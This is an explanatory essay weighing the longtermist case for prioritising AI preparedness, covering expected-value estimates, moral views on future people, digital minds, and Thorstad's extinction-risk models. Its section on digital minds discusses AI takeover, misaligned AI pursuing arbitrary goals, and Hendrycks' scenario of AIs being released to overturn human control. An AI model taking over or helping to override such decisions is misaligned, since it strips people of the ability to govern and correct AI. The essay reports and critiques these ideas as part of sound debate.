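# Preparing for advanced AI for the sake of the long-run future: how to judge its priority

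## The claim and the ideas it uses

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Most of the debate about it began within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good. Some philosophers and funders in and around that movement hold the more specific view that preparing for advanced artificial intelligence deserves very high priority, because AI may shape everything that comes after it. If they are right, a good deal of money, research talent and official attention is now misdirected.

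### What there is to prepare for

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use a more exact test: performance in at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI does most of the research that improves AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a period would likely produce a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade.

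AI safety, in the narrow sense, is the effort to keep advanced AI systems under human control. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, many people who expect superintelligence think everything depends on solving this problem. On this view, humanity permanently loses power if alignment fails, but if it succeeds, people can use the aligned AI to solve whatever problems remain.

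They reject this "all or nothing" picture and argue for AGI preparedness, which means working now on the whole range of problems that AGI would raise. These include control of AI, the danger that a few people use AI to seize power, new weapons of mass destruction, the legal standing of digital beings that may deserve moral concern, and claims to resources beyond Earth. Many of these problems are not really about AI, just as most of the troubles of the Industrial Revolution were not about steam engines. Addressing one can also make another worse. For example, gathering AGI development into a single project might ease the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put more power into fewer hands.

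Anyone deciding what to fund needs separate evidence for each part of AGI preparedness. A donor who becomes convinced that a misaligned AI could take over, for example, has a reason to fund alignment research but not yet any particular reason to fund work on space law.

### The steps of the argument

The case for the claim runs through seven steps:

1. Future people count. Benefits and harms to people who do not yet exist matter morally.
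2. Very much is at stake. The future could hold vastly more people, or vastly more of whatever else has value, than the present does.
3. AI may settle it soon. There is a real chance that advanced AI, within years or decades, will fix which of the possible futures comes about.
4. What people do now can last. At least some present actions change the course of events for centuries or longer.
5. People can tell good effects from bad. They have grounds for expecting the lasting changes to be improvements.
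6. The work can succeed. Extra money and effort have a fair chance of bringing those changes about.
7. It beats the alternatives. The same resources would do less good elsewhere.

Defenders of the claim mostly reason in terms of expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On this reasoning, the argument can succeed with much weaker versions of several of its steps. One such step is the weight given to future people. Bostrom calculated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that Earth alone could hold at least 10^16 more human lives if a billion people live on it at a time for another billion years. A donor who values each of those lives at a thousandth of a present one would still count them as equivalent to 10^13 present lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive.

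If the weight is zero, however, the lives that extinction would prevent are no longer a reason to think extinction so much worse than other disasters. Roberts (2025) holds in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that, other things being equal, a world with an additional child is exactly as good as a world without that child. Someone who shares this view can still care a great deal about how well future people live.

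The steps about AI's timing and the chance of success are also matters of degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, and possible within a decade. Their case for preparing does not depend on certainty, because they argue that much of the preparation has little downside if the explosion never comes.

This slack has limits because the discounts multiply. A tenfold discount at each of four steps leaves one ten-thousandth of the original value, so the claim could fail without any single step being false. How much that matters depends on how large the stakes were to begin with, which philosophers dispute. In a simple model in *High risk, low reward*, extinction risk is 20% in every century, and the whole expected future is worth only four times as much as one century of human existence. People who think the future is worth far more than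 that, and also that present risk is high, usually rely on the time of perils, the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

The claim depends more heavily on whether effects last. If everything that today's work achieves fades within a few decades, the size of the far future is irrelevant, and AI preparation has to be judged against other priorities on its near-term benefits alone. There must be a real chance that an effect will last, though it need not be certain. Extinction is permanent. For other outcomes, advocates appeal to lock-in, a state in which some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, becomes very hard to change for a very long time.

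The claim also needs some reason to expect that an action's long-run effects will be good on balance, though for an expected-value argument they need only be slightly more good than bad in expectation. Two problems can undermine that expectation. Washing out is the tendency of an action's long-run effects to become unpredictable, so that good and bad possibilities cancel in expectation. Cluelessness, a deeper problem, is having no good grounds for judging whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of an alternative. A vast future solves neither problem, because an expected effect of zero stays zero however much it is multiplied, and if the effects are bad on balance, a larger future makes the mistake worse.

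The comparison with other causes is necessary because "priority" is a comparative word. Anyone who weakens that step must also weaken the conclusion, from the top priority to one of several.

None of this requires strong longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions today, the best option is the one with the best effects on the far future. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) state it as the thesis that, in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything from some surprisingly distant date onwards, say 100 years from now. They measure benefits by what an agent could expect when choosing, regardless of what then happens.

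A person who accepts this thesis may still think that something other than AI is the best way to help the far future. Rejecting the thesis is also compatible with ranking AI preparation high, since an AI catastrophe would kill or disempower people alive today. The claim assumes only that long-run outcomes are among the things that count, so it does not depend on consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes decide whether an act is right.

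### What could be lost

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. By "humanity" Bostrom means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so that descendants very unlike *Homo sapiens* could carry the potential on. He sorts existential catastrophes into four classes:

- human extinction;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
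- flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a dismal and irremediable form;
- subsequent ruination, in which a mature civilisation with good prospects later loses them.

Exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe remains unsettled. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. An event can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, if a world dictatorship took power and had only a 5% chance of ever falling, humanity would keep its potential, in the sense that a splendid future would still be possible, but most of the expected value would be lost.

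*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses a different division, between surviving and flourishing. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding, this century, an event that destroys nearly all future value, such as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future realistically possible. On that scale, the value of the future is roughly S multiplied by F. A stable, moderately pleasant civilisation that wastes nine tenths of its opportunities counts as survival with a low F. Under a broad reading of "drastic loss of potential", the same civilisation could count as an existential catastrophe. Two people who give different figures for existential risk may therefore agree about the future and disagree only about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

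### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

To compare AI preparation with, say, malaria control, one needs a common measure. Effective altruists mostly use a framework with three factors: scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little is being done) and tractability (how much extra work would achieve), which some writers call solvability. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the framework. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours then developed a quantitative version together with staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the aim is to estimate the good that one extra unit of resources does, a dollar or a year of labour. *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, sets the factors out as ratios:

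- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Suppose a donor with $100,000 is choosing between two invented problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of it | 10,000 years of healthy life | 100,000 years of healthy life |
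| Share solved by 1% more resources | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Present yearly spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Increase from an extra $100,000 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good done by the $100,000 | 1,000 years of healthy life | 100 years of healthy life |

If problem B is ten times as large as problem A but already receives a hundred times the funds, extra money does ten times as much good on problem A. Funding gaps this large occur in practice. 80,000 Hours estimates annual spending at about $300 billion on global health and under $100 million on work against factory farming.

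Neglectedness counts because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. *Against neglectedness* disputes how much weight the factor should carry. 80,000 Hours itself concedes that neglect is a good sign only where others have passed over a problem for bad reasons, for instance because they do not value the people who would benefit from solving it. Longtermists believe that others fail to value future generations in this way.

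The framework needs to be applied carefully to AI. Its results depend on how one defines a problem, and narrow, well-chosen problems tend to rank above broad ones. Multiplying the scale of "making the arrival of AGI go well" by the neglectedness of "legal rights for digital beings" gives a high score that describes no actual problem. Scale also depends on values. 80,000 Hours judges it from a longtermist view and notes that people with other values can use their own. The framework also has no separate factor for whether work helps or does harm. Estimating the share of a problem that extra work would solve assumes that one can recognise a solution, so the estimate of tractability has to include the possibility that the work backfires, which is easy to forget.

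### From Parfit to Forethought

The argument took its modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), which compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion. The war that kills everyone might therefore prevent nearly all of civilised history.

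Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the lost sum of happiness. Others, who see little value in such a sum, would mourn the loss of the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements lie in future centuries. The comparison therefore does not depend only on the number of people. It assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. It also ranks outcomes without giving probabilities and leaves open what anyone should do. Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, reported on psychologists who asked ordinary people to make the comparison, and attributed people's difficulty in reflecting on the long term to gut feeling.

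The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the ranking into a guide to action. He first defined the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he asked whether a utilitarian should try to speed technology up, given that every second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies forgoes more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative estimate. He answered that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people could realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

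Bostrom's 2013 paper added a rule of thumb he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He reported that people who had studied the matter typically put existential risk this century at 10–20%, and warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. The philosopher Toby Ord brought the argument to a wider public in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *High risk, low reward* quotes his estimate that the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is "one in six: Russian roulette".

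Meanwhile, other philosophers were making the claim less dependent on utilitarianism. In 2013, Nick Beckstead argued from somewhat broader assumptions than Bostrom's that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory. Greaves and MacAskill went further in 2021, defending strong longtermism across a range of moral views and comparing its expected benefits with those of distributing bednets against malaria.

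Most of this work treated AI as one danger among several. AI became the main concern in two 2025 publications from Forethought, a research organisation. In March, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued for broad preparation for an intelligence explosion. In August, MacAskill departed from the spirit of maxipok in the essay series *Better Futures*. Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a superb future to a mediocre one. MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is comparable in priority to ensuring survival itself.

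## Deciding how much future people count

Greaves and MacAskill argue for strong longtermism by comparing the good that $100 can do in the near and far future. Their near-future benchmark is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life in malarial regions for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as roughly the most good that money can do in the near future. If another use of $100 does many times as much expected good in the far future, without net harm in the near future, then strong longtermism holds for anyone deciding where to give.

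### The premises and the numbers

The comparison has four premises:

1. Welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.
2. The best option is the one with the greatest expected total of welfare.
3. The expected number of future lives is enormous.
4. Money spent now can make a lasting good future more likely.

Greaves and MacAskill adopt the utilitarian premise about total welfare for convenience and later relax it. They take their estimates of the number of future lives from scenarios by the researcher Toby Newberry. Ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years comes to 10^14. A settled solar system could support 10^27 lives and a settled Milky Way 10^36, or 10^45 if digital minds are possible. The largest scenarios dominate the expected number of lives, since even a 0.01% credence in the Milky Way scenario without digital minds adds 10^32.

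They use 10^24 as their main estimate, which they consider conservative. This estimate depends on small credences in vast futures, which raises the worry that tiny probabilities are deciding the result, so they also run the argument with 10^18 and 10^14. The smallest figure assumes no space settlement and no digital minds. The table shows the expected number of lives saved per $100, or the equivalent in value.

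| Use of $100 | 10^24 future lives | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI work beats bednets, and the figure for AI work has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of such catastrophes. They made that judgement in 2021, when the field was tiny, and they call the field's neglect crucial to the argument.

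On these figures, $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so it does more good than $100 spent on bednets if everything the catastrophe would destroy, including future lives, counts for more than 25 billion present lives, about three times the world's population. This threshold falls if AI risk is higher than 0.1% and rises if the money achieves less.

A later version of the paper appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, from the same volume, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard case covers only a small set of risks and choices. For example, a donor could accept the whole case without learning anything about school funding.

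### How the answer changes with the moral view

On the total view, creating a happy life is as good as adding the same amount of welfare to lives that already exist. All 10^14 lives in the smallest estimate then count in full, and AI work exceeds the threshold by a factor of 4,000.

Person-affecting views hold that an act is good only if it is good for someone who exists anyway. On these views, extinction deprives no future person of anything, because those people never exist. Only the eight billion people alive now count, and they have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe but fall short of 25 billion. Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI threatens more than extinction. A huge population may follow whether or not an AI system, or a dictator using one, takes over, and work done now affects how well those people live. "Wide" person-affecting views can count this as a gain, since they match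 the people in one future with those in the other and compare their welfare pair by pair. "Narrow" views cannot, because the two futures contain different individuals. The reply also assumes that the AI-run future contains beings with welfare. If machines that feel nothing replace humanity, a person-affecting view treats the case like extinction.

A positive rate of pure time preference, which means counting welfare for less merely because it comes later, weakens the case for AI work more. Suppose the rate is 1% a year and Earth goes on supporting ten billion lives a century. The whole future then counts for about as much as one undiscounted century, or ten billion lives, and the estimate for AI work falls below the one for bednets. Including space settlement does not change this, because if the 10^36 lives of a settled Milky Way began 10,000 years from now, they would together count for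 less than one present life. At 0.1% a year, the future counts for about 100 billion lives, and the estimate for AI work is again higher than the one for bednets, by a factor of four.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that discounting future welfare at even a modest rate would defeat their argument, and they rely on the near-consensus among moral philosophers that the right rate is zero. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed with a zero rate. Economists also discount future goods because later generations may be richer or may not exist, but neither reason makes a future person's welfare matter less.

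Other views put a ceiling on total value, so further happy lives add less and less. A galaxy of happy people may then be hardly better than one well-populated planet, and the difference between 10^14 and 10^24 lives stops mattering. If the ceiling applies only to future lives, AI work beats bednets when the ceiling is worth more than 25 billion present lives. If it applies to all the welfare in history, bednets lose value too, because saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world already near its ceiling. An early extinction could still keep the world far below that ceiling. Greaves and MacAskill similarly think that risk aversion strengthens their case, because the work in question prevents catastrophes.

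### What a critic must give up

Many critics believe that longtermism fails on moral grounds alone, no matter how large the future is or how well we could improve it. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, works out what someone must accept to hold that position. He compares a guaranteed benefit to everyone now alive with a long shot that has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving future people better lives. The long shot also changes who those future people are, since any action with such wide effects alters when people conceive children. In-Principle Longtermism is the thesis that at least one such long shot is better than at least one such guaranteed benefit.

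Wilkinson first considers a case without risk, in which a great life scores 1 and a merely okay life scores 0. In a world that favours the present, Ann, who is alive now, has 1, while two future people, Bo and Cy, have 0 each. In a world that favours the future, Ann has 0, and two different future people, Di and Ed, have 1 each. Some critics say the future-favouring world cannot be better, because it is not better for anyone who would otherwise have existed.

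Now imagine a world in which Ann and Bo have 1 and Cy has 0. Like the future-favouring world, it has two great lives and one okay life, so the two are equally good if identities make no difference. It also has the same people as the present-favouring world, with Bo better off and nobody worse off, so it must be better than that world. The future-favouring world must therefore be better than the present-favouring one too.

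A critic can answer that identities do make a difference. Wilkinson's next proof does not assume otherwise. It compares three worlds, A, B and C, with three people in each. A and B share one person, who is better off in A. B and C share another, who is better off in B, and C and A share a third, who is better off in C. By the critic's reasoning, B is not better than A, C is not better than B, and A is not better than C. If worlds with equal populations are always comparable, all three must be equally good. If the life of someone who exists only in A then improves, A becomes better than it was, and so better than C. But the person whom A and C share is still better off in C, so the critic has to deny that A is better than C.

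The problem of risk comes up again in a chain of gambles. The chain starts with a great future for certain, and each step lowers the probability very slightly while making the future vastly better. Each step is an improvement unless a vast gain can fail to outweigh a tiny loss of probability, and enough steps lead to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic future. The table lists the main sets of principles that a critic cannot accept in full.

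| What the critic denies | Principles of which at least one must go |
|---|---|
| A better future can beat a better present, without risk | A world with more total welfare, higher average welfare and less inequality is better |
| The same | Identities do not matter; a world is better if the same people exist, some better off and none worse off; "better than" is transitive |
| The same | Worlds with equal populations are comparable; the same-people principle; transitivity |
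| A long shot for the future can beat a sure benefit now | The risk-free verdict; transitivity; a large enough gain outweighs a tiny loss of probability |
| The same | Identities do not matter; more welfare is better in a one-person world; an option with better chances at every level of value is better; unaffected parts of the world do not change which option is better |

Some ways of helping the future, such as preventing extinction, also increase its population. To cover these cases, Wilkinson adds the principle that if one outcome is better than another, it remains better when one extra, extremely well-off person is added to it.

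Each of the moral views above means giving up something different. Person-affecting theorists reject the irrelevance of identity, and those with narrow views also reject comparability. Greaves and MacAskill find rejecting comparability implausible, but these theorists may do so without much regret. Pure discounting conflicts with the same-people principle as Wilkinson uses it, because he takes it to imply that moving a life from one century to another leaves the world equally good. Bounded value is incompatible with the chain of gambles, because close to a ceiling no improvement makes up for a small loss of probability. A bound on total welfare also lets distant history affect present choices, so the number of happy lives in ancient Egypt would bear on whether to take a gamble today.

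These are real drawbacks, though none is a contradiction. The results also don't show that anyone has a long shot worth taking, only that some long shot would be worth taking if it were available. Wilkinson himself thinks critics would do better to dispute the factual claims.

### From what is best to what people ought to do

A critic could accept all of Wilkinson's results about which outcomes are better and still deny that anyone has to act on them. Greaves and MacAskill try to answer this objection with an argument from high stakes. They say one ought to choose a near-best option when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor, and no serious moral constraint forbids it. They think decisions about where to give and which career to follow meet these conditions. They do not think the argument justifies atrocities for the sake of the future, since constraints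 against those are close to absolute.

Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to each of very many people can add up to a duty. This objection applies to AI safety because spending $100 on it gives any one future person at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of benefiting, while a bednet gives one child noticeable protection. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a Briton in the Second World War could have had a duty to fight even though the expected benefit to any other individual was tiny. They admit that their examples do not involve passing up a chance to save many identified people.

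Special duties to people alive now raise a further difficulty. If it is permissible for parents to favour their children, perhaps it is also permissible for a generation to favour its contemporaries. Andreas Mogensen calls this "discounting for kinship", and Greaves and MacAskill cite his work for the view that it is unlikely to discount the future steeply enough to defeat longtermism. By their own numbers, assuming 10^14 future lives, a donor would have to value one contemporary as much as more than 4,000 future people before bednets became a better use of money than AI work.

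Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, gives different grounds for partiality. He argues that caring as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He thinks this undermines at least the strongest versions of longtermism, but that people should plausibly do much more for the far future than they now do.

### Whether digital minds count as heirs

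Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants with at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones. Including digital life raises Newberry's total for Earth alone from 10^14 to 10^18. This broad definition also complicates the case against an AI takeover, because the AIs themselves might be among the beings whose welfare makes the future so valuable.

Matthew Barnett uses this point to challenge the usual longtermist argument for delaying AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would end civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity could continue it and fill the galaxy with minds. Bostrom's judgement that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay therefore does not automatically apply to AI as it does to asteroids. Barnett concludes that the usual argument depends on a preference for the human species, which is not a utilitarian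 reason. He agrees that everyone's death would be terrible for those who died, but adds that delay also harms people now alive if it postpones medical advances. A utilitarian could still defend delay by showing that AIs would lack consciousness, suffer or pursue worse goals. Barnett thinks advocates of delay have seldom made that case. Without it, he says, an AI civilisation could as easily be better than a human one as worse.

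He needs that symmetry to be nearly exact. If an AI civilisation were in expectation just a tenth less valuable than a human one, then on Bostrom's arithmetic reducing takeover risk by one percentage point would still justify about a million years of delay. Not knowing which civilisation would be better does not make them equal in expectation, and the way a takeover happens is some evidence about which would be better. Many of the goals a misaligned AI might pursue have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. This is a reason to work on the goals AI systems acquire, but not a reason to prefer humans as such.

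Consciousness may not determine who counts morally, either. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing can go well or badly for it. A sum of welfare would leave out such a being.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, thinks impartiality between humans and AIs is itself dangerous. In September 2026 he attacked its influence at AI companies in the AI Frontiers essay *Suicidal Compassion*. He argues that total utilitarianism would favour giving AIs everything if they could turn resources into happiness far more efficiently than people can. He cites a proposal by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom to give such beings 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%, and objects that nobody can control events precisely enough to guarantee the human share.

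He writes that utilitarians at AI companies "do not need to endorse human extinction to pose a threat". He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought this would lock in a disastrous future might release AIs able to overturn it, accepting some risk of extinction for the sake of a happier universe.

The scenario exposes a real conflict within impartial welfare-maximising, but the evidence that people at AI companies would act this way is weak. Hendrycks relies on an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. He also quotes Tom Davidson of Forethought saying that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but acknowledges that Davidson meant a single human ruler, not a democracy. Longtermism by itself doesn't recommend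 releasing the AIs either. The duty that Greaves and MacAskill defend applies only when fulfilling it would violate no serious moral constraint, and overriding a democratic decision would surely violate one.

As an alternative, *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that an agent weigh each being's wellbeing, w, by its connectedness to the agent, c, and maximise the sum of c × w. Egoism sets c to 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, while utilitarianism sets it to 1 for everyone. Eigenism lies between them and measures connectedness by how much of the agent's identity, such as memories, values and relationships, another being carries. When several beings carry the same piece, they split the credit for it. A hundred trillion generic AIs would therefore add little to the sum, and a community acting for its own shared identity would have no reason to let them replace it.

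The same formula also gives future humans less weight. Because carriers split the credit, total connectedness at any moment cannot exceed 1, however many people there are. Hendrycks adds that connectedness tends to decay as information passes down the generations, which acts as a discount rate. He still condemns gambling with civilisation's survival, but a reader who adopts eigenism to protect humanity from replacement can no longer cite 10^24 descendants as a reason for doing so.

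Splitting the credit has stranger consequences too. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that if one person is being tortured, creating a million tortured copies of him would hardly make things worse, because the copies would share his weight. In a world of miserable people, adding many who were slightly less miserable would count as a great improvement. The blogger also takes the paper's illustrative estimates to imply that a person matters 360 billion times more to himself than a foreign stranger does. These objections predate the September essay.

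*Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains replies to the essay. The person who shared the essay called it well informed but rejected its conclusions. One commenter described effective altruists as almost obsessively worried about extinction, and noted that utilitarians can favour human survival because they doubt that AIs will have wellbeing, or that it will be positive. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is false, and pointed out that slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality implied. Another commenter worried that weighting concern by closeness could excuse racism and sexism, though Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism.

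A further reply is that even someone who wants flourishing AI successors has to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue arbitrary goals rather than anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Another commenter doubted this because an AI told to maximise its own wellbeing might succeed and wipe out humanity in the process. If the reply is right, people who disagree about whether AIs are acceptable successors can agree on funding alignment research. They would still disagree about how long humans should keep control and what legal standing digital minds should have.

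## Calculating what it is worth to lower extinction risk

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe by all the lives the future might hold. This treats the future as safe once the present danger has passed, although a civilisation that survives this century must also survive later ones. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad includes those later dangers in the calculation. He finds that, under a wide range of assumptions, reducing the danger is worth less in a more dangerous world. He accepts expected value and counts extra happy lives in full, without relying on discounting, risk aversion or person-affecting views.

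### The Simple Model

Thorstad begins with a model of Toby Ord's in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. In the model, extinction ends all value, which leaves out the chance that another species or aliens would replace us.

Humanity reaches the end of this century with probability 1 − r, the end of the next with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

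v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% per century, the round figure Thorstad uses for pessimists, and 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives the century, it gets v for that century plus a future again worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The action adds fr to the probability of surviving, so its value is fr × v/r, or fv.

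Because r cancels, halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century like the present. When the risk is higher, the action removes more danger but protects a shorter future, and here the two effects balance. They don't balance for reductions of equal size in percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2%, but 0.005v if it is 20%.

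A century of human life is still worth a great deal, as Greaves and MacAskill's comparison of AI work with bednets shows. On their smallest estimate of future lives, AI work beats bednets by a factor of 4,000. With a constant 20% risk and ten billion lives a century, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives instead of 10^14, and the factor falls to two. But this calculation keeps their deliberately low 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe, which fits badly with a total risk of 20%. Suppose instead that AI accounts for half of the 20%, and $1 billion still averts 1% of AI catastrophes. That removes 0.5% of the total risk (f = 0.5%), and AI work beats bednets by a factor of 200. So even without the astronomical numbers, AI work can still come out ahead under the Simple Model if $1 billion really averts that share of AI catastrophes.

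### When later centuries are worth more

Future centuries may hold more people, living better lives. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the nth century be n times that of the present one (linear growth) or n^2 times (quadratic growth). Cutting this century's risk r by a fraction f raises the probability of reaching every later century by the same proportion, fr/(1 − r), so the cut is always worth that proportion of the value of the future.

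| Growth in value | Value of the future | Value of cutting this century's risk by f |
|---|---|---|
| None | v(1 − r)/r | fv |
| Linear | v(1 − r)/r^2 | fv/r |
| Quadratic | v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r^3 | fv(2 − r)/r^2 |

The formulas give the following results for a 10% cut. The last row adds cubic growth, which might happen if civilisation spread through space in all directions at a fixed speed.

| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
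|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

If the value of each century grows over time, most of the future's value lies in distant centuries, which humanity is very unlikely to reach if extinction risk stays high. The chance of surviving fifty centuries is about 90% if the risk is 0.2% per century, but about 1 in 70,000 if it is 20%. Under quadratic growth, someone who thinks the risk is 20% should therefore value the same proportional cut in risk about 11,000 times less than someone who thinks it is 0.2%.

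If the value of each century grows exponentially, the expected value of the future can be infinite despite the risk of extinction. With a 20% risk per century, value would only have to rise by 25% each century forever. Thorstad finds such growth implausible. He points out that if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries.

Lowering risk in this and every future century is worth less than one might expect. In the Simple Model, cutting risk by a fraction f in every century is worth v/r × f/(1 − f). If the risk is 20% per century, a permanent 10% cut is worth five ninths as much as a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth as much as 45 centuries. The value grows without limit only as the cut approaches 100%, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could achieve that.

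### The time of perils

Thorstad accepts that the astronomical numbers could return if humanity is living through a time of perils.

Suppose the perils last N centuries, counting this one, with risk r in each. Risk then falls to a much lower level, q, and stays there. By the Simple Model's formula, the safe future is worth v(1 − q)/q. Cutting this century's risk by f adds fr to the probability of surviving it, but humanity must then get through N − 1 more perilous centuries, which it does with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). The value of the cut is

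fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q + fv[1 − (1 − r)^N]

The part after the plus sign is the gain during the perils, which never exceeds fv. The total depends almost entirely on the part before the plus sign.

Suppose extinction risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. The chance of surviving the next century is 80%, so the cut adds 1.6 points to the chance of reaching the safer period. Reaching that period is worth 9,999v, so the cut is worth about 160v. The table gives the value of the same cut in other cases.

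| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

For the cut in extinction risk to be worth a million times as much as the present century, risk after the perils would have to fall to about 1.6 in 100 million per century if the perils last two centuries, and to about 3 in 10 billion if they last twenty. If centuries became more valuable after the perils, risk would not have to fall as far.

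A short time of perils also reverses the effect of pessimism. The term r(1 − r)^(N−1) increases with r until r reaches 1/N, so if the perils last two centuries, a higher estimate of present risk makes reducing it more valuable, up to a risk of 50%. If they last fifty centuries, this holds only up to 2%. Thorstad compares this to personal safety. Someone with a 20% daily chance of dying over one weekend should take great care to survive it, but someone who faces that chance every day for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

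### Whether the perils will end

Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments can support a fall in risk from 20% to 0.01%, a 2,000-fold reduction. Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea, hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its power. Ord goes further and hopes that civilisation as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds too little detail in these accounts to show why risk would fall so far. Unity, for instance, would lead governments to count the whole world's losses, not just their own country's. But China and India each already contain more than 15% of the world's people, so the losses their governments count would rise less than sevenfold.

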